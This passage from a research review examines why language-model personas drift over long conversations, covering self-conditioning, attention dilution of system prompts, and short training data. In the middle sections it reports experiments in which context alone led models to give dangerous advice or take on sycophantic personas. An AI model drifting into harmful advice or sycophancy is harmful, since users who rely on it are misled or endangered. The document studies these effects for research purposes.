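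At about step 100, Serval then changed one of the model's own lines so that the count was ten too high. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the true count came before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count, usually within one step.

This supports the claim that a model follows its own earlier replies, but it complicates the idea that doing so makes drift grow. The model kept adding one to the previous count, as the task required, so it would have made no new mistakes on the turn-by-turn measure that Sinha and colleagues used. Similarly, an assistant that once gives itself the wrong name might keep using that name for the rest of the conversation without its persona changing in any other way.

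Serval also shows that something other than the model's own replies can cause the first error. When he inserted a block of irrelevant text before each message, the counter failed in all 20 runs and rarely recovered. In a follow-up of 15 runs, he gave a single reminder after the first error. The count then stayed correct to the end in four runs, recovered but later failed again in four, and never recovered in five. The other two runs had only a brief recovery or ended too soon to judge. The correction may often have failed to last because the model still had many of its own wrong lines to continue from.

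One result counts against self-conditioning as a full explanation. Errors in spotting duplicates became more common late in the run, even when Serval counted only steps with no earlier mistake of any kind for the model to copy. The rate rose from about 0.1% of steps before step 200 to more than 1% afterwards. But the later rate rests on only five errors on each machine, and the hardest duplicates, which repeat a record from 150 or 300 steps earlier, could only appear late.

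### Building on a premature answer

In ordinary conversation, a model often replies before it has all the facts, so its own guess is already in the conversation when the rest arrive. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) studied this by taking complete instructions, such as a math word problem, and revealing them piece by piece over several messages. All 15 models did substantially worse than when they received the whole instruction at once, according to *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen et al., 2026). Laban and colleagues attributed this mainly to models making assumptions about the missing details and trying to give a final answer too early.

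Their comparison changes how the user delivers the information, so it cannot show how much harm the model's own replies do. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran a more direct test with the same method and five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They replayed 2,973 finished conversations with the user's messages unchanged, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last reply again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller set of 264 conversations, the gain was 0.069 with the one-word replacement and 0.068 when they repeated the word to match the original reply's length, so shorter contexts do not explain the improvement.

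The gain is small compared with the problem. Across the five models, revealing the task in pieces lowered scores by about 0.19 on average, and neutralizing the replies recovered roughly a seventh of that. The average also hides large effects in both directions. The edit rescued 303 of 595 failed conversations on tasks with a right or wrong answer, but spoiled 195 of 1,329 successful ones. Scores for DeepSeek V3.2 fell by 0.149, and coding tasks got worse as well, probably because a model often needs its earlier draft. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) expresses the harm as an inequality:

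P(correct | user's messages, model's earlier replies) < P(correct | user's messages)

Results from Li, Li and colleagues suggest that this holds for some models and tasks but is reversed for others. When they neutralized one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong, about 32% of the edits helped, 58% made no difference and 11% did harm. Replies close to the end mattered no more than earlier ones. Some of the improvements were probably luck, because a conversation that failed once may succeed when rerun. When they repeated 60 of the most consequential edits twice more, only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times.

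Huang and colleagues studied real chats instead of constructed tasks. In one, a user asked for code using the UMAP method and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model wrote correct code when its earlier reply was removed from the context, but with that reply included, it carried over a setting that suited only UMAP and introduced a bug. Huang and colleagues call this context pollution and say that habits of style can carry over too, which makes it more relevant to persona. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often gave answers at least as good as those with the full history, and the answers were about 25% shorter because the models repeated themselves less. But the main comparison measured the quality and relevance of answers, and the evidence on style consists of selected examples.

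### A persona carried by yes-or-no answers

The most direct evidence that a model's replies can pass on a persona comes from *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, in which Feng and Radmard (2025) asked models nonsense questions, such as whether teaspoons would whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami. The models could answer only "Yes" or "No", so each answer carried at most one bit of information and had no obvious connection with anyone's character.

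The researchers tested Mistral Small 24B and Llama 3.1 8B. They first told a model to play either a persona that gave dangerous advice in a single area, such as medicine, finance or sports, or one that gave sound advice. The model answered some questions in that area and then the nonsense questions, and the researchers recorded how strongly it leaned toward yes or no. They kept the nonsense questions on which the two personas differed most. In a fresh conversation with no persona instruction, they showed the model those questions with the answers one persona had favored, then tested how it responded to questions about safety.

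In most cases, answers from the dangerous persona made dangerous advice more likely than when the same questions, in the same order, were answered at random. For Mistral this happened in every area tested, and answers from a persona that was reckless about one subject also affected advice about others. Llama was less consistent. Only the medical persona's answers had a reliable effect in all areas, and Llama's financial advice hardly changed.

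Simple copying does not easily explain this result, because a model cannot produce dangerous sports advice by repeating "Yes" and "No". The user's side of the conversation was also the same in both conditions, so the change must have come from the replies. The answers contained some information about the earlier persona, as persona inference would predict if each answer is slightly more probable under one persona than another.

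However, the experiment was designed to detect a weak effect. The researchers picked the questions that best separated the personas, and they measured small shifts in the probability of prepared answers instead of counting dangerous replies. Radmard's summary reports the direction of the shifts but not their size. The effect could be larger in a real conversation because ordinary replies carry far more than one bit of information, but nobody selects those replies for how well they identify a persona.

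One variation produced the opposite of a self-reinforcing loop. Before asking the nonsense questions, the researchers removed the instruction to give dangerous advice but left the advice itself in the first conversation. Mistral's answers then made later advice safer than random answers did. Radmard suggests that the model may have taken on a defensive persona because its own turns contained bad advice with no reason for it. If so, an off-persona reply can make the next one more or less careful, depending on what else the context contains.

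### Replacing the replies and keeping the user's messages

Testing self-conditioning requires taking a conversation in which an assistant has drifted, replacing its replies with on-persona ones or another model's, leaving the user's messages unchanged, and scoring the persona of the next reply. Feng and Radmard's experiment comes close to this, but no published experiment appears to have done it with ordinary free-form replies.

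*CAPE* (2025), a framework for testing the personality of language models in context, reports a similar experiment with a 120-item multiple-choice personality questionnaire. The models chose option (c) only two or three times. When the researchers falsely recorded (c) as the answer to every previous item, all the models chose it more often, and Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B switched to it completely. Most of the models kept some of their usual answers, which suggests that dispositions in the weights partly counteract the effect of the history. But a long run of identical letters is easy to copy, so a model that continues it may not have acquired the personality those answers describe.

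Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, also kept the user's messages fixed but did not swap any replies. They changed the weights of Llama-3.1-8B to suppress unwanted personas, such as a sycophantic one, and then held five-turn conversations with a standing instruction to play the unwanted persona. Each model kept its own replies in the context. The edited model resisted sycophancy throughout, with scores between 94.5 and 99.5 out of 100. Its earlier balanced answers might have helped, but the change to the weights could explain the result by itself.

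A proper swap would have its own difficulty, because users respond to what an assistant has said. If the original user wrote "stop being so gloomy" and the new replies are cheerful, the conversation no longer makes sense, and the model may react to the mismatch instead. Researchers could limit the problem by swapping only replies that the user never addressed, or by scripting user messages that fit either version. The loop may also be weak in ordinary chats. A strong loop should tie each reply closely to the one before, but Lu and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's successive positions on the Assistant Axis. This axis is a direction in the model's activations that separates the default Assistant from other characters.

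## Do early instructions lose influence as the conversation grows?

Attention dilution could make an assigned persona fade even if nothing in the conversation suggested another character and the model had never slipped out of its role. On this account, a model playing a vampire returns to plain prose because the instruction to play one has less influence on each new word as the conversation grows.

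### How a passage's share of attention shrinks

Attention works through many small units called heads, which operate side by side in every layer of the network. When the model predicts the next token, a head gives each token in the context a score for how relevant it is at that point. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

weight of token *j* = exp(score of *j*) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens in the context

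The weights add to one because the formula divides each exponential by their total. The head outputs an average of the information stored at each token, using these weights. Suppose a context has three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. If a fourth token arrives with a score of 1, it gets a weight of 20%, and the first token's weight drops to 53% even though its score is still 2.

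In the simplest case, every token gets the same attention score, so a passage's share of the attention equals its share of the text. A 200-token system prompt then gets 20% of the attention in a 1,000-token context and 1% in a 20,000-token one.

Trained models do not score all tokens equally, and post-training gives them a reason to favor the system prompt. If each prompt token scores higher than other tokens by a fixed margin *m*, it counts as much as *w* = exp(*m*) ordinary tokens. For a prompt of *P* tokens in a context of *n* tokens:

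share of the prompt = *wP* / (*wP* + *n* − *P*)

For a 200-token prompt, the formula gives:

| One prompt token counts as | Share at 1,000 tokens | Share at 20,000 tokens | Share at 100,000 tokens | Share reaches one half at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ordinary token | 20% | 1% | 0.2% | 400 tokens |
| 10 ordinary tokens | 71% | 9% | 2% | 2,200 tokens |
| 100 ordinary tokens | 96% | 50% | 17% | 20,200 tokens |

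If the prompt's attention scores exceed those of other text by a fixed margin, its share of attention still shrinks as the conversation grows, though the decline is delayed. To keep that share constant, the margin would have to grow with the logarithm of the amount of other text. As a conversation grows from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens, the text outside the prompt grows about 25-fold, so the margin would have to rise by ln(25), or about 3.2. A network might learn to do this over the lengths it was trained on, although its scores can't grow without limit. We therefore can't tell from this arithmetic whether the prompt loses enough attention in a real conversation to change the replies.

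### Eight rounds between two chatbots

The account goes back to Li and colleagues, who studied how long a chatbot keeps following its instructions. They wrote 100 system prompts that set, for example, a character, a language, an answer format or some facts to remember. They paired each prompt with a probe question and a short program that scored the answer from 0 to 1. For the instruction "Always reply in French", the question might be what the chatbot does as a tourist in London, and the program would estimate the probability that the answer was in French.

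Two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, each with its own instruction, talked to each other for eight rounds, with one playing the user. To test the other copy, the researchers went back to a given round, replaced the user's message with the probe question and scored the new answer. The probes therefore did not affect the rest of the conversation.

Across 200 conversations with randomly paired instructions, the tested chatbot gradually stopped following its own instructions as each conversation went on. GPT-3.5 did better, but its stability in following instructions still fell by about 10%.

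The tested chatbot also began to follow the other chatbot's instruction, which was never in its context. It could only have picked this up from the other chatbot's messages, for instance from their joyful tone. Dilution can explain why the tested chatbot's own instruction stopped counteracting this influence. But if dilution were the only cause, LLaMA2 should have returned to its default manner, as the models in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' study did. Adopting another speaker's style requires a second process, such as persona inference or copying.

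Li and colleagues then measured the share of one attention head's attention that went to the system prompt in a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, over 12 conversations. This share dropped sharply from one turn to the next but stayed almost level while the model was writing a reply.

Equal attention to every token would not produce that pattern. With a 200-token prompt and a 100-token question, the prompt's share of attention would fall from 67% to 40% as the model writes a 200-token reply. It would fall just as fast whether the user or the model wrote the new text.

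The researchers offer a geometric explanation. The model represents each token as a vector, a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers assumed that the system prompt's vectors lie in a narrow cone and proved, for a simplified network, that the vectors for tokens the model writes stay in nearly the same cone. The vectors for a user's tokens can point in other directions and widen the cone. The researchers think this widening corresponds to the loss of attention to the system prompt between turns.

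This makes the drops plausible but doesn't predict their size. If the user's tokens pointed in random directions, the cone would fill the whole space after about four tokens per dimension. For LLaMA2-70B, which has 8,192 dimensions, that is more than 32,000 tokens, about eight times its context window. A second result covers partial widening, but it describes only the cone's size, not where the tokens lie within it.

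The evidence linking attention to behavior was also weak. The attention data came from one of roughly 1,000 heads in a model with 7 billion parameters, while the behavioral data came from a chat model ten times larger. Li and colleagues say that they observed "merely the co-occurrence of instruction drift and attention decay". Both increased over the conversation, but so would anything else that builds up with time, including the evidence for another persona.

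They also compared LLaMA2-7B with its chat version, which had gone through RLHF, and found that the chat version gave the system prompt more attention. This suggests that post-training teaches a preference like the one in the table. The comparison measured only attention, so it doesn't show that the chat version drifted less.

### Forcing the model to attend to its instructions

If lost attention causes the drift, returning some of it should help. Li and colleagues did this with a method they call split-softmax, which changes the weights while the model runs and requires no retraining. Let π be the system prompt's total share of attention in a head. The method replaces it with a larger share and scales everything else down to fit:

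new share of the prompt = π^*k*, with *k* between 0 and 1

A smaller *k* gives a stronger effect. With *k* = 0.5, a share of 20% becomes 45% and a share of 1% becomes 10%, so the relative gain is largest when the prompt's share has fallen the most. Tokens within the prompt keep the same weights relative to each other, as do tokens within the conversation.

The test used LLaMA2-chat-70B and five of the system prompts, one from each category, in all 20 ordered pairs. Because changing a model's attention can damage its other abilities, the researchers compared methods at settings that reduced scores equally on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. One alternative method repeated the system prompt before the user's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the system prompt and amplifies the difference between the two predictions.

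For the same drop in MMLU score, split-softmax kept the chatbot at least as close to its instructions as repetition or guidance did. It worked best early in the conversation, while repetition worked best later. Guidance was very effective in the first round but became less effective over a long conversation. Guidance amplifies the difference the prompt makes to the predictions, and that difference had probably become small by then.

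The success of split-softmax, which increases a chatbot's attention to its prompt, is only weak evidence for dilution. It is consistent with the prompt's influence having faded, but extra attention might make a chatbot follow any instruction more closely, whatever caused it to drift.

### Two prompts followed by the same text

In an ordinary conversation, the text after the prompt changes as the prompt gets further away. To keep that text fixed, Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, followed two different prompts with the same Wikipedia passage. One prompt might mention rain in Paris and the other snow. Xiang then compared the model's activations at each token of the passage. Because the passage was identical, any difference between the two runs had to come from the prompts.

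The difference shrank roughly as a power of the distance from the prompt:

difference after *t* tokens ≈ constant × *t*^(−α)

If a model attended equally to all earlier tokens and the information had no other route, α would be 1, and ten times the distance would leave a tenth of the difference. In trained models, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first layers. At 0.6, ten times the distance leaves a quarter of the difference, and a hundred times leaves 6%.

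The rate hardly depended on how different the prompts were. In a late layer of the trained Pythia-160m, α was 0.69 when the prompts differed by a single word and 0.70 when they were unrelated sentences. If system prompts behave the same way, a vivid persona description would outlast a faint one only because it starts with a larger effect.

The prompt's influence faded more slowly than it would under equal attention, partly because of what Xiang calls relay. The first tokens after the prompt carry some information about it, and later tokens can get that information from them without attending to the prompt. In untrained networks, relay accounted for most of the late difference, and α was only 0.2 to 0.5. Training reduced relay, so the prompt's influence faded faster in trained models than in untrained ones.

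Another explanation is that models learn in training to ignore text that doesn't help them predict what comes next. The weather in Paris, for example, is useless for predicting an unrelated encyclopedia article. Some evidence for this is that the late layers of trained models kept the trace of the prompt for longer when Xiang shuffled the sentences of the passage. In Pythia-1b, α fell from 0.60 to 0.48 for one-word differences. Shuffling didn't change the amount of text, so dilution by length can't explain the drop. Xiang suggests that coherent text gives these layers something relevant and recent to attend to, but did not test this.

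The results also conflict with the geometric account of the plateau. If a model's own words barely weaken its prompt's influence, the difference should shrink more slowly when the model writes the passage itself. In a preliminary run, Xiang found that α was the same, to within 0.1, whether the model or a person wrote the passage.

### A limit too distant to matter

Xiang also proves that the difference must eventually vanish. For a network with *L* layers and prompts of at most *P* tokens, the theorem states:

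difference after *t* tokens ≤ *C* × *P* × (*L* + ln *t*)^(*L*−1) / *t*

*C* is a constant that depends on the network's weights. The division by *t* comes from dilution, and the logarithm comes from relay, which can add one logarithmic factor for every layer after the first. A power of a logarithm grows more slowly than *t*, so the right-hand side goes to zero as *t* grows. The proof requires attention scores to stay within fixed limits, so it doesn't cover designs that scale the scores up as the context grows.

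The bound is not useful for the measured conversations because *C* is enormous. It becomes useful only when *t* is much larger than *P* × exp(Δ), where Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest scores that a head gives at one point in the text. exp(Δ) measures how strongly the head can favor one token over another at most, so it plays the same role as *w* in the earlier table.

In the lower layers of the trained Pythia-160m, the gap was typically 17 or 18, so one token can count as much as ten million others. For a prompt of 25 tokens, the bound would start to apply only after hundreds of millions of tokens. Xiang measured only up to about 2,000 tokens and acknowledges that the theorem does not predict the values of α found in trained models.

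The measurements come from a preprint by one independent researcher, who ran everything on a laptop. The five models had between 160 million and 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than any leading assistant has. The prompts were usually a sentence long, far shorter than the system prompt in Paul's case. Most importantly, the models in the fading experiments had only been pre-trained. Post-training rewards a model for following its system prompt, so a chat model may well retain instructions for longer than these models retained text such as a remark about the weather.

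### The effect of a prompt on the words themselves

A difference in activations matters only if it changes the model's output. In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on the predicted words in larger models. They had the base model Llama-3.1-8B write poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals, and cut each poem off at 100 tokens. They then fed the poems back to the model after a prompt that presented each one as something to rate, and recorded how much each token's probability changed.

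The change was largest at the start of a poem and, according to the fitted curve, roughly halved between the 10th and 100th tokens. EuroLLM-9B and Mistral-7B-Instruct behaved similarly.

In two other post-trained models, gemma-2-9b-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the effect also weakened, but switching from writing to rating still mattered more than just rewording the request. Even for Llama, the data are consistent with a lasting effect anywhere from zero to more than a third of the starting level. A hundred tokens are too few to show whether a prompt's influence disappears or levels off.

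The halving could also occur without dilution, because later text can make a prompt redundant. Once a model has read fifty tokens of a poem about a hedgehog, the poem largely determines what can come next, and most prompts would lead to similar predictions.

### What the model retains and what the text carries

Xiang distinguishes the trace a prompt leaves inside the model from the trace it leaves in the text. To study the text, Xiang let models continue freely from two different prompts and trained a simple classifier to identify the prompt from a few words of the continuation. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer tell the prompts apart when they differed in a detail, in phrasing or in genre. It could still identify the prompt's language, with 81% accuracy for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84% for Pythia-160m, where guessing would give 50%.

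Yet when both prompts were followed by the same text, the internal trace of the prompt's language faded about as fast as the trace of a single word. The language must therefore have survived mainly through the text. A French prompt makes the first words French, and French words make more French words likely, with little further influence from the prompt. This part of the study used only three hand-written scenes. Some of the Qwen runs still switched languages partway through.

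A persona may persist in the same way, as Paul's did when the conversation history contained enough in-character replies. Dilution would then make the persona easier to disrupt without removing it. After a run of out-of-character replies, the diluted instruction would be too weak to restore it.

Dilution combined with self-conditioning makes a different prediction from persona inference alone about text that favors neither persona. Under persona inference, an instruction contributes a fixed amount to the log-odds sum, which later evidence can outweigh but not reduce, so neutral text should have no effect. Under dilution, the contribution itself shrinks, so neutral text should weaken the persona. The filler control relies on this difference. Xiang's passages favored neither rain nor snow, and the trace still faded. This supports dilution, although what faded was a detail rather than a persona.

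### Does restoring attention stop the fading?

To test whether dilution causes the fading, Xiang canceled the dilution by adding a bonus to each prompt token's score. The bonus was the logarithm of the ratio of context length to prompt length, which is roughly the growing margin calculated earlier. In a late layer of the untrained Pythia-160m, α fell from 0.35 to 0.06, so the prompt's trace hardly faded. In the trained model, α fell from 0.65 to 0.25.

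The bonus also raised the trained model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 16%. As a control, Xiang gave the same bonus to a stretch of text just after the prompt. This raised perplexity by 10% but lowered α only to 0.53, so general damage to the model does not explain the main result. A version of the bonus tuned separately for each head stopped the fading completely, but it raised perplexity by at least 140%, which makes the result weak evidence about how the original model works.

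Xiang concludes that dilution is necessary for the fading in these networks. The evidence for this is reasonably good, but it concerns the fading of a trace in the activations, and the behavioral results are weaker.

In the test closest to a real conversation, Xiang told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer only in French, while a user asked in English for successive chapters of a story over eight turns. Without a bonus, 25 of 32 conversations (78%) stayed in French throughout. With a bonus that grew with the context, 27 of 32 (84%) or 29 of 32 (91%) did, depending on the bonus's strength. Xiang describes these differences as trends rather than significant effects.

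A constant bonus of the same average size did about as well, with 84% and 88%. If instructions weaken because the context grows, a bonus that grows with it should work better than a constant one, but eight turns are too few to tell. Even if the context became eight times as long, the stronger of the growing bonuses would rise by only 0.5, which makes each prompt token count about 1.7 times as much. Xiang attributes the benefit to the extra attention, not to the shape of the correction.

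Extra attention to its instructions can also lead a model to write about them. In a separate test with single long replies, the attention bonus raised the share of outputs that went on to discuss the instruction from 19% to between 56% and 69%. The test forced every reply to a fixed length, and much of this discussion was filler the model added after its story had ended.

### Why attention weights are a poor guide to influence

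An attention weight measures how much of a token's stored information enters an average, but not whether that information matters. The clearest example is the attention sink, the large share of attention that trained language models often give to the first token even though it carries almost no information about the content. In the trained Pythia-160m, that token received 5% to 10% of the attention in the upper layers.

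A sum of attention over the system prompt's tokens can include the attention sink, because the first token normally comes at or before the start of the prompt. Xiang found that sinks, along with punctuation marks inside the prompt, eventually dominated the measured attention to the prompt while carrying nothing specific to it. The sum also misses information relayed through later tokens, which does not appear as attention to the prompt. As a result, attention weights predicted how quickly the prompt's influence faded only during a short period early in training. This is a serious problem for the evidence from LLaMA2-7B, which consists of this kind of sum in a single attention head.

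But sinks don't appear to cause the fading. In Pythia-160m, prompts began to fade faster between training steps 128 and 512, when the first token still received no more than 0.3% of the attention.

Defenders of dilution can reply that their account does not depend on attention weights being a good measure of the prompt's influence. Xiang compared activations, Marklová and colleagues recorded word probabilities, and the prompt's effect shrank in both. In the first layer of one trained Qwen model, attention to the prompt also declined as predicted, on average, out to 2,048 tokens.

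That reply shows that influence fades, but not that it fades enough to change a persona. An instruction that makes French a thousand times as likely as English could lose most of its influence, and the model would still answer in French. Short reminders that don't restate the persona can also slow drift, which suggests that the model can still use the original description when reminded of it.

Another version of the account attributes the problem to the content of the competing text. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Patel and colleagues (2026) argue that attention in these networks lacks executive control, the ability to concentrate harder on a task as distractions increase. If so, a conversation full of distracting material should weaken a persona more than the same amount of dull text, whereas the simple dilution account predicts no difference.

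*Prompting Against Persona Drift* reports that Robinette and colleagues (2026) found that models of several designs followed instructions less well as conversations grew longer. They built a form of attention that processes instructions and other text along separate pathways, presumably so that the two no longer compete for attention. However, following instructions involves more than keeping a persona, and a decline over longer conversations is consistent with several of the competing explanations.

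### Drift when there is no instruction to lose

Another, simpler objection to dilution is that the models Lu and colleagues saw drift without a system prompt had no early instruction to lose. Their default persona came from the weights, which apply in full to every token however long the conversation gets. Li and colleagues also tested an empty system prompt, but it was the simulated user's prompt rather than the tested chatbot's, so the result doesn't bear on this question.

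One reply is to limit the dilution claim to drift from assigned roles and explain drift from the default persona some other way. Dilution would then account for only one of the two kinds of drift, whereas persona inference would account for both.

A more ambitious reply is that the opening exchanges act as a kind of instruction. On this view, the first ordinary questions and answers establish that a helpful assistant is speaking, and later text dilutes them. But if the later exchanges are just as ordinary, they support the Assistant persona equally well, so adding more of them should not cause drift. The model would drift only if the later text suited another character better, and then the cause would be the content of that text rather than its length.

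The chat format makes it harder to argue that models drift from their default Assistant persona because the cues for it are too far back. Chat software puts a marker before each of the assistant's turns to show who speaks next, so a model that drifts still has a cue for the Assistant only a few tokens back. Such markers can have a strong effect. The base model that Marklová and colleagues used tended not to write a poem at all unless the text was laid out as an exchange between a user and an assistant.

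## Does training on short exchanges fail to cover long conversations?

A marker can cue the Assistant only as well as training has taught the model to respond to it. According to the training-length account, most of that training may have covered only the first few rounds of a conversation. In post-training, the model learns how the Assistant answers an opening question and perhaps a follow-up. Post-training hardly covers situations like round 40, so the model has to extrapolate the persona from shorter conversations. Researchers call this kind of mismatch between training and use a distribution shift.

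Supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training that uses example replies, shows how the mismatch arises. It adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity:

loss = −(sum over all tokens in the example replies of log P(token | everything before it))

If every training example is a single question and answer, the model learns to predict each token from only the question and the part of the answer before it. The training loss therefore doesn't depend on what the model would write in round 40 of a conversation. But the same weights produce the replies in every round, so training on opening questions also changes later replies. The dispute is about how much of that training carries over to later rounds.

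### Turns, tokens and poor earlier replies

Training data can lack long conversations in three senses, which people often confuse. It can have too few conversations with many turns, too few with many tokens, or too few in which the assistant's earlier replies were already poor. Someone who trades one-line jokes with an assistant for 60 rounds produces many turns but little text. Someone who pastes in a novel and asks for a summary does the reverse. Even a three-round chat can include the kind of rude first reply that people preparing training examples would normally throw out.

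Each of these gaps would produce a different pattern of drift. If training lacked conversations with many turns, drift should increase with the number of turns, even when the messages are short. If it lacked long contexts, the persona should be less stable even in the first reply after a single very long document. If the training conversations rarely included poor replies, drift should follow a poor reply in a conversation of any length, while a long history of good replies should not cause it. This last gap would also help explain self-conditioning, because a model with little training in recovering from a poor reply is more likely to continue the pattern.

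### How short the open training sets are

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing It in Post*, compared two large public sets of example conversations. Tulu concentrates on skills such as math and coding, while SmolTalk's creators wanted to make small models better at conversation. The researchers labeled the examples by subject, using a language model, and counted the turns in each.

Of the 911,782 labeled examples in Tulu, 870,819 (95.5%) have a single round and the other 40,963 have more. About 1.8% of all the examples have exactly two rounds, so at most 2.7% reach a third.

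SmolTalk is reported to be 70% multi-turn, but those conversations are short. Nearly 40% of the set's conversations have six messages, or three rounds. Another 28% have three messages, an odd number that suggests the count included a system prompt. If so, those examples have only one round, and the multi-round share is closer to 42%. No other multi-turn length makes up as much as 0.5% of the set.

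The subject labels also show roughly how many examples these sets contain of keeping an assigned persona. Role-play accounts for 6% of Tulu's multi-turn examples, or about 2,500 conversations, and 4.6% of SmolTalk's, or about 33,000. Training on Tulu would therefore give a model very few examples of keeping a character for more than one reply.

Both sets cover only supervised fine-tuning, and later stages of post-training use other data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on its Llama 3 models, describes dialogues in which annotators talked to models and compared alternative replies at each turn. These dialogues averaged 3.8 turns, and the training examples made from them averaged 1,042 tokens. This data is short, but it partly addresses the lack of poor earlier replies, because each history includes the models' own answers, good and bad.

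Djuhera and colleagues note that most of the post-training data behind leading models is not public, so outsiders can't check whether the most widely used assistants were also trained on short conversations.

The standard tests are short too. In *Hy-MultiTurn*, Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026) compared their Chinese-language test with earlier ones and found that hardly any of the earlier tests went past 20 turns. A developer who relied on those tests could easily miss a weakness that appears only later. Their own tasks run from 12 to 76 turns, and GPT-5.5, the best of 22 model configurations, met every requirement in 41.1% of its responses. But Ye and colleagues deliberately selected hard tasks and did not compare them with short versions, so the low score does not show that length was the problem.

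### What happened when researchers added longer conversations

To test whether training on short conversations does harm, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026), in *TURNWISE*, had to separate the difficulty of a conversation from the difficulty of the request. They took requests from AlpacaEval, an existing test of single answers, and placed related questions and answers before them, for up to eight user turns in all. The last request made sense by itself, so a model could answer it both with and without the earlier conversation.

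GPT-4.1 judged the answers in two ways. The first score is the share of cases in which a model's answer after the conversation beats its own answer to the request alone, so a score below 50% means the conversation made the answers worse. The second compares the model's answer after the conversation with GPT-4's answer to the request alone. Graf and colleagues used fixed replies from GPT-4 for the earlier assistant turns, so a model's own mistakes couldn't build up. They also kept the conversations below about 4,700 tokens to avoid testing how well models handle long texts.

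Most models gave worse answers after a conversation than in a single turn. The answer given after a conversation beat the single-turn answer 40.2% of the time for GPT-5 Chat and 47.6% for GPT-5.2. Qwen 3 8B did slightly better after a conversation, at 53.2%.

The researchers then trained Olmo 3 7B, a model whose training data is public and mostly single-turn. They took real user requests from that data and had GPT-4.1 write user messages to come before each one, either paraphrases of the request or related questions. Each synthetic conversation had two to eight user turns and ended with the original request. For fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 32B wrote the replies.

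Adding 10,000 of these conversations to supervised fine-tuning raised the model's score against its own single-turn answers from 30.1% to 42.9%. Its score against GPT-4 rose from 10.0% to 24.1%, while the score for requests without a conversation changed little, from 23.9% to 25.1%. However, the model became worse at following precise instructions and lost about five points on MMLU. Preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, largely avoided these losses. With 20,000 added conversations, some from a model talking to itself, the score against the model's own answers rose from 35.0% to 44.2%.

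These gains could have come from the extra chat data rather than the extra turns. Graf and colleagues checked this by cutting a mixed set of 10,000 added conversations down to different lengths:

| User turns in the added training data | Fine-tuning: wins against own single-turn answer | Fine-tuning: wins against GPT-4 | Preference tuning: wins against own single-turn answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added data | 30.1% | 10.0% | 35.0% |
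| 1 | 40.2% | 16.9% | 38.9% |
| Up to 2 | 43.5% | 20.7% | 41.6% |
| Up to 4 | 41.8% | 21.3% | 42.9% |
| Up to 8 | 41.9% | 20.7% | 40.9% |

Fine-tuning on the one-turn versions gave most of the gain against the model's own answers and about two-thirds of the gain against GPT-4. Adding a second turn improved both measures further. Training on conversations longer than two turns made no clear further difference, even though the test conversations had up to eight turns. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two between rows mean little.

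This result only partly fits the training-length account. Some training on follow-ups does seem to matter, but the model did about as well at eight turns after training on two turns as after training on eight. If models extrapolate that easily, a lack of 40-round training examples might not matter much either. But eight turns is far short of the dialogues of more than 100 rounds in which Luz de Araujo and colleagues saw characters fade, so the extrapolation may not hold at that length.

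The study also measured answer quality, not persona. A judge that picks the better answer may prefer a correct reply in a changed tone to a duller one in the usual tone, so a rise or fall in the score doesn't show whether the persona drifted.

### Long documents and weak replies

There is clearer evidence that training on examples with too few tokens can matter. In *LongAlign*, Bai, Lv and colleagues (2024) further pre-trained a small model, ChatGLM3-6B, to read up to 64,000 tokens. They then fine-tuned it on ordinary short conversations plus 0, 5,000 or 10,000 examples with long documents. On requests that involved 10,000 to 100,000 tokens of material, GPT-4 rated the resulting models 3.73, 5.97 and 6.21 out of 10. Their scores on a test of short conversations hardly differed. Fine-tuning on short conversations alone did not teach the model to respond well to requests about long texts, even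 though it could already read them.

But these models were tested on questions about documents, not on their character, and a model that summarizes a long report badly may still be polite.

There is less evidence on the effect of poor earlier replies. Graf and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of GPT-4 writing the earlier replies. The fine-tuned model without added conversations fell from 30.1% to 28.4% against its own answers, and the version with 10,000 added conversations fell from 41.9% to 40.9%. So weaker replies did little damage, whether or not the model had trained on longer conversations. But GPT-3.5's replies were still competent and in character. The test would need rude or confused replies to show how a model handles a real slip.

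Ye and colleagues found that when a user kept revising a price, Gemini 3.1 Pro's final answer gave an old figure that remained in its earlier replies. Models made fewer such errors when the context contained only the user's messages, but they also recalled passing remarks from early in the conversation less well. More training on conversations with outdated or mistaken replies might teach a model when to disregard its earlier replies, but the study did not test this.

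### Teaching a model to stay Napoleon

Developers were working on the problem of assigned personas fading before most of this research. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier generation of its models, the first versions trained with human feedback tended to forget an initial instruction after a few turns, such as a user's instruction to act as Napoleon.

Meta's remedy, Ghost Attention, changed the training examples rather than the attention mechanism. Meta produced dialogues with the instruction attached to every user message, so that every reply followed it, and then deleted the instruction from all but the first turn. In the resulting conversations, the assistant kept following an instruction the user had given only once. Meta also shortened the instruction in half of the examples, for instance from "Always act as Napoleon from now" to "Figure: Napoleon."

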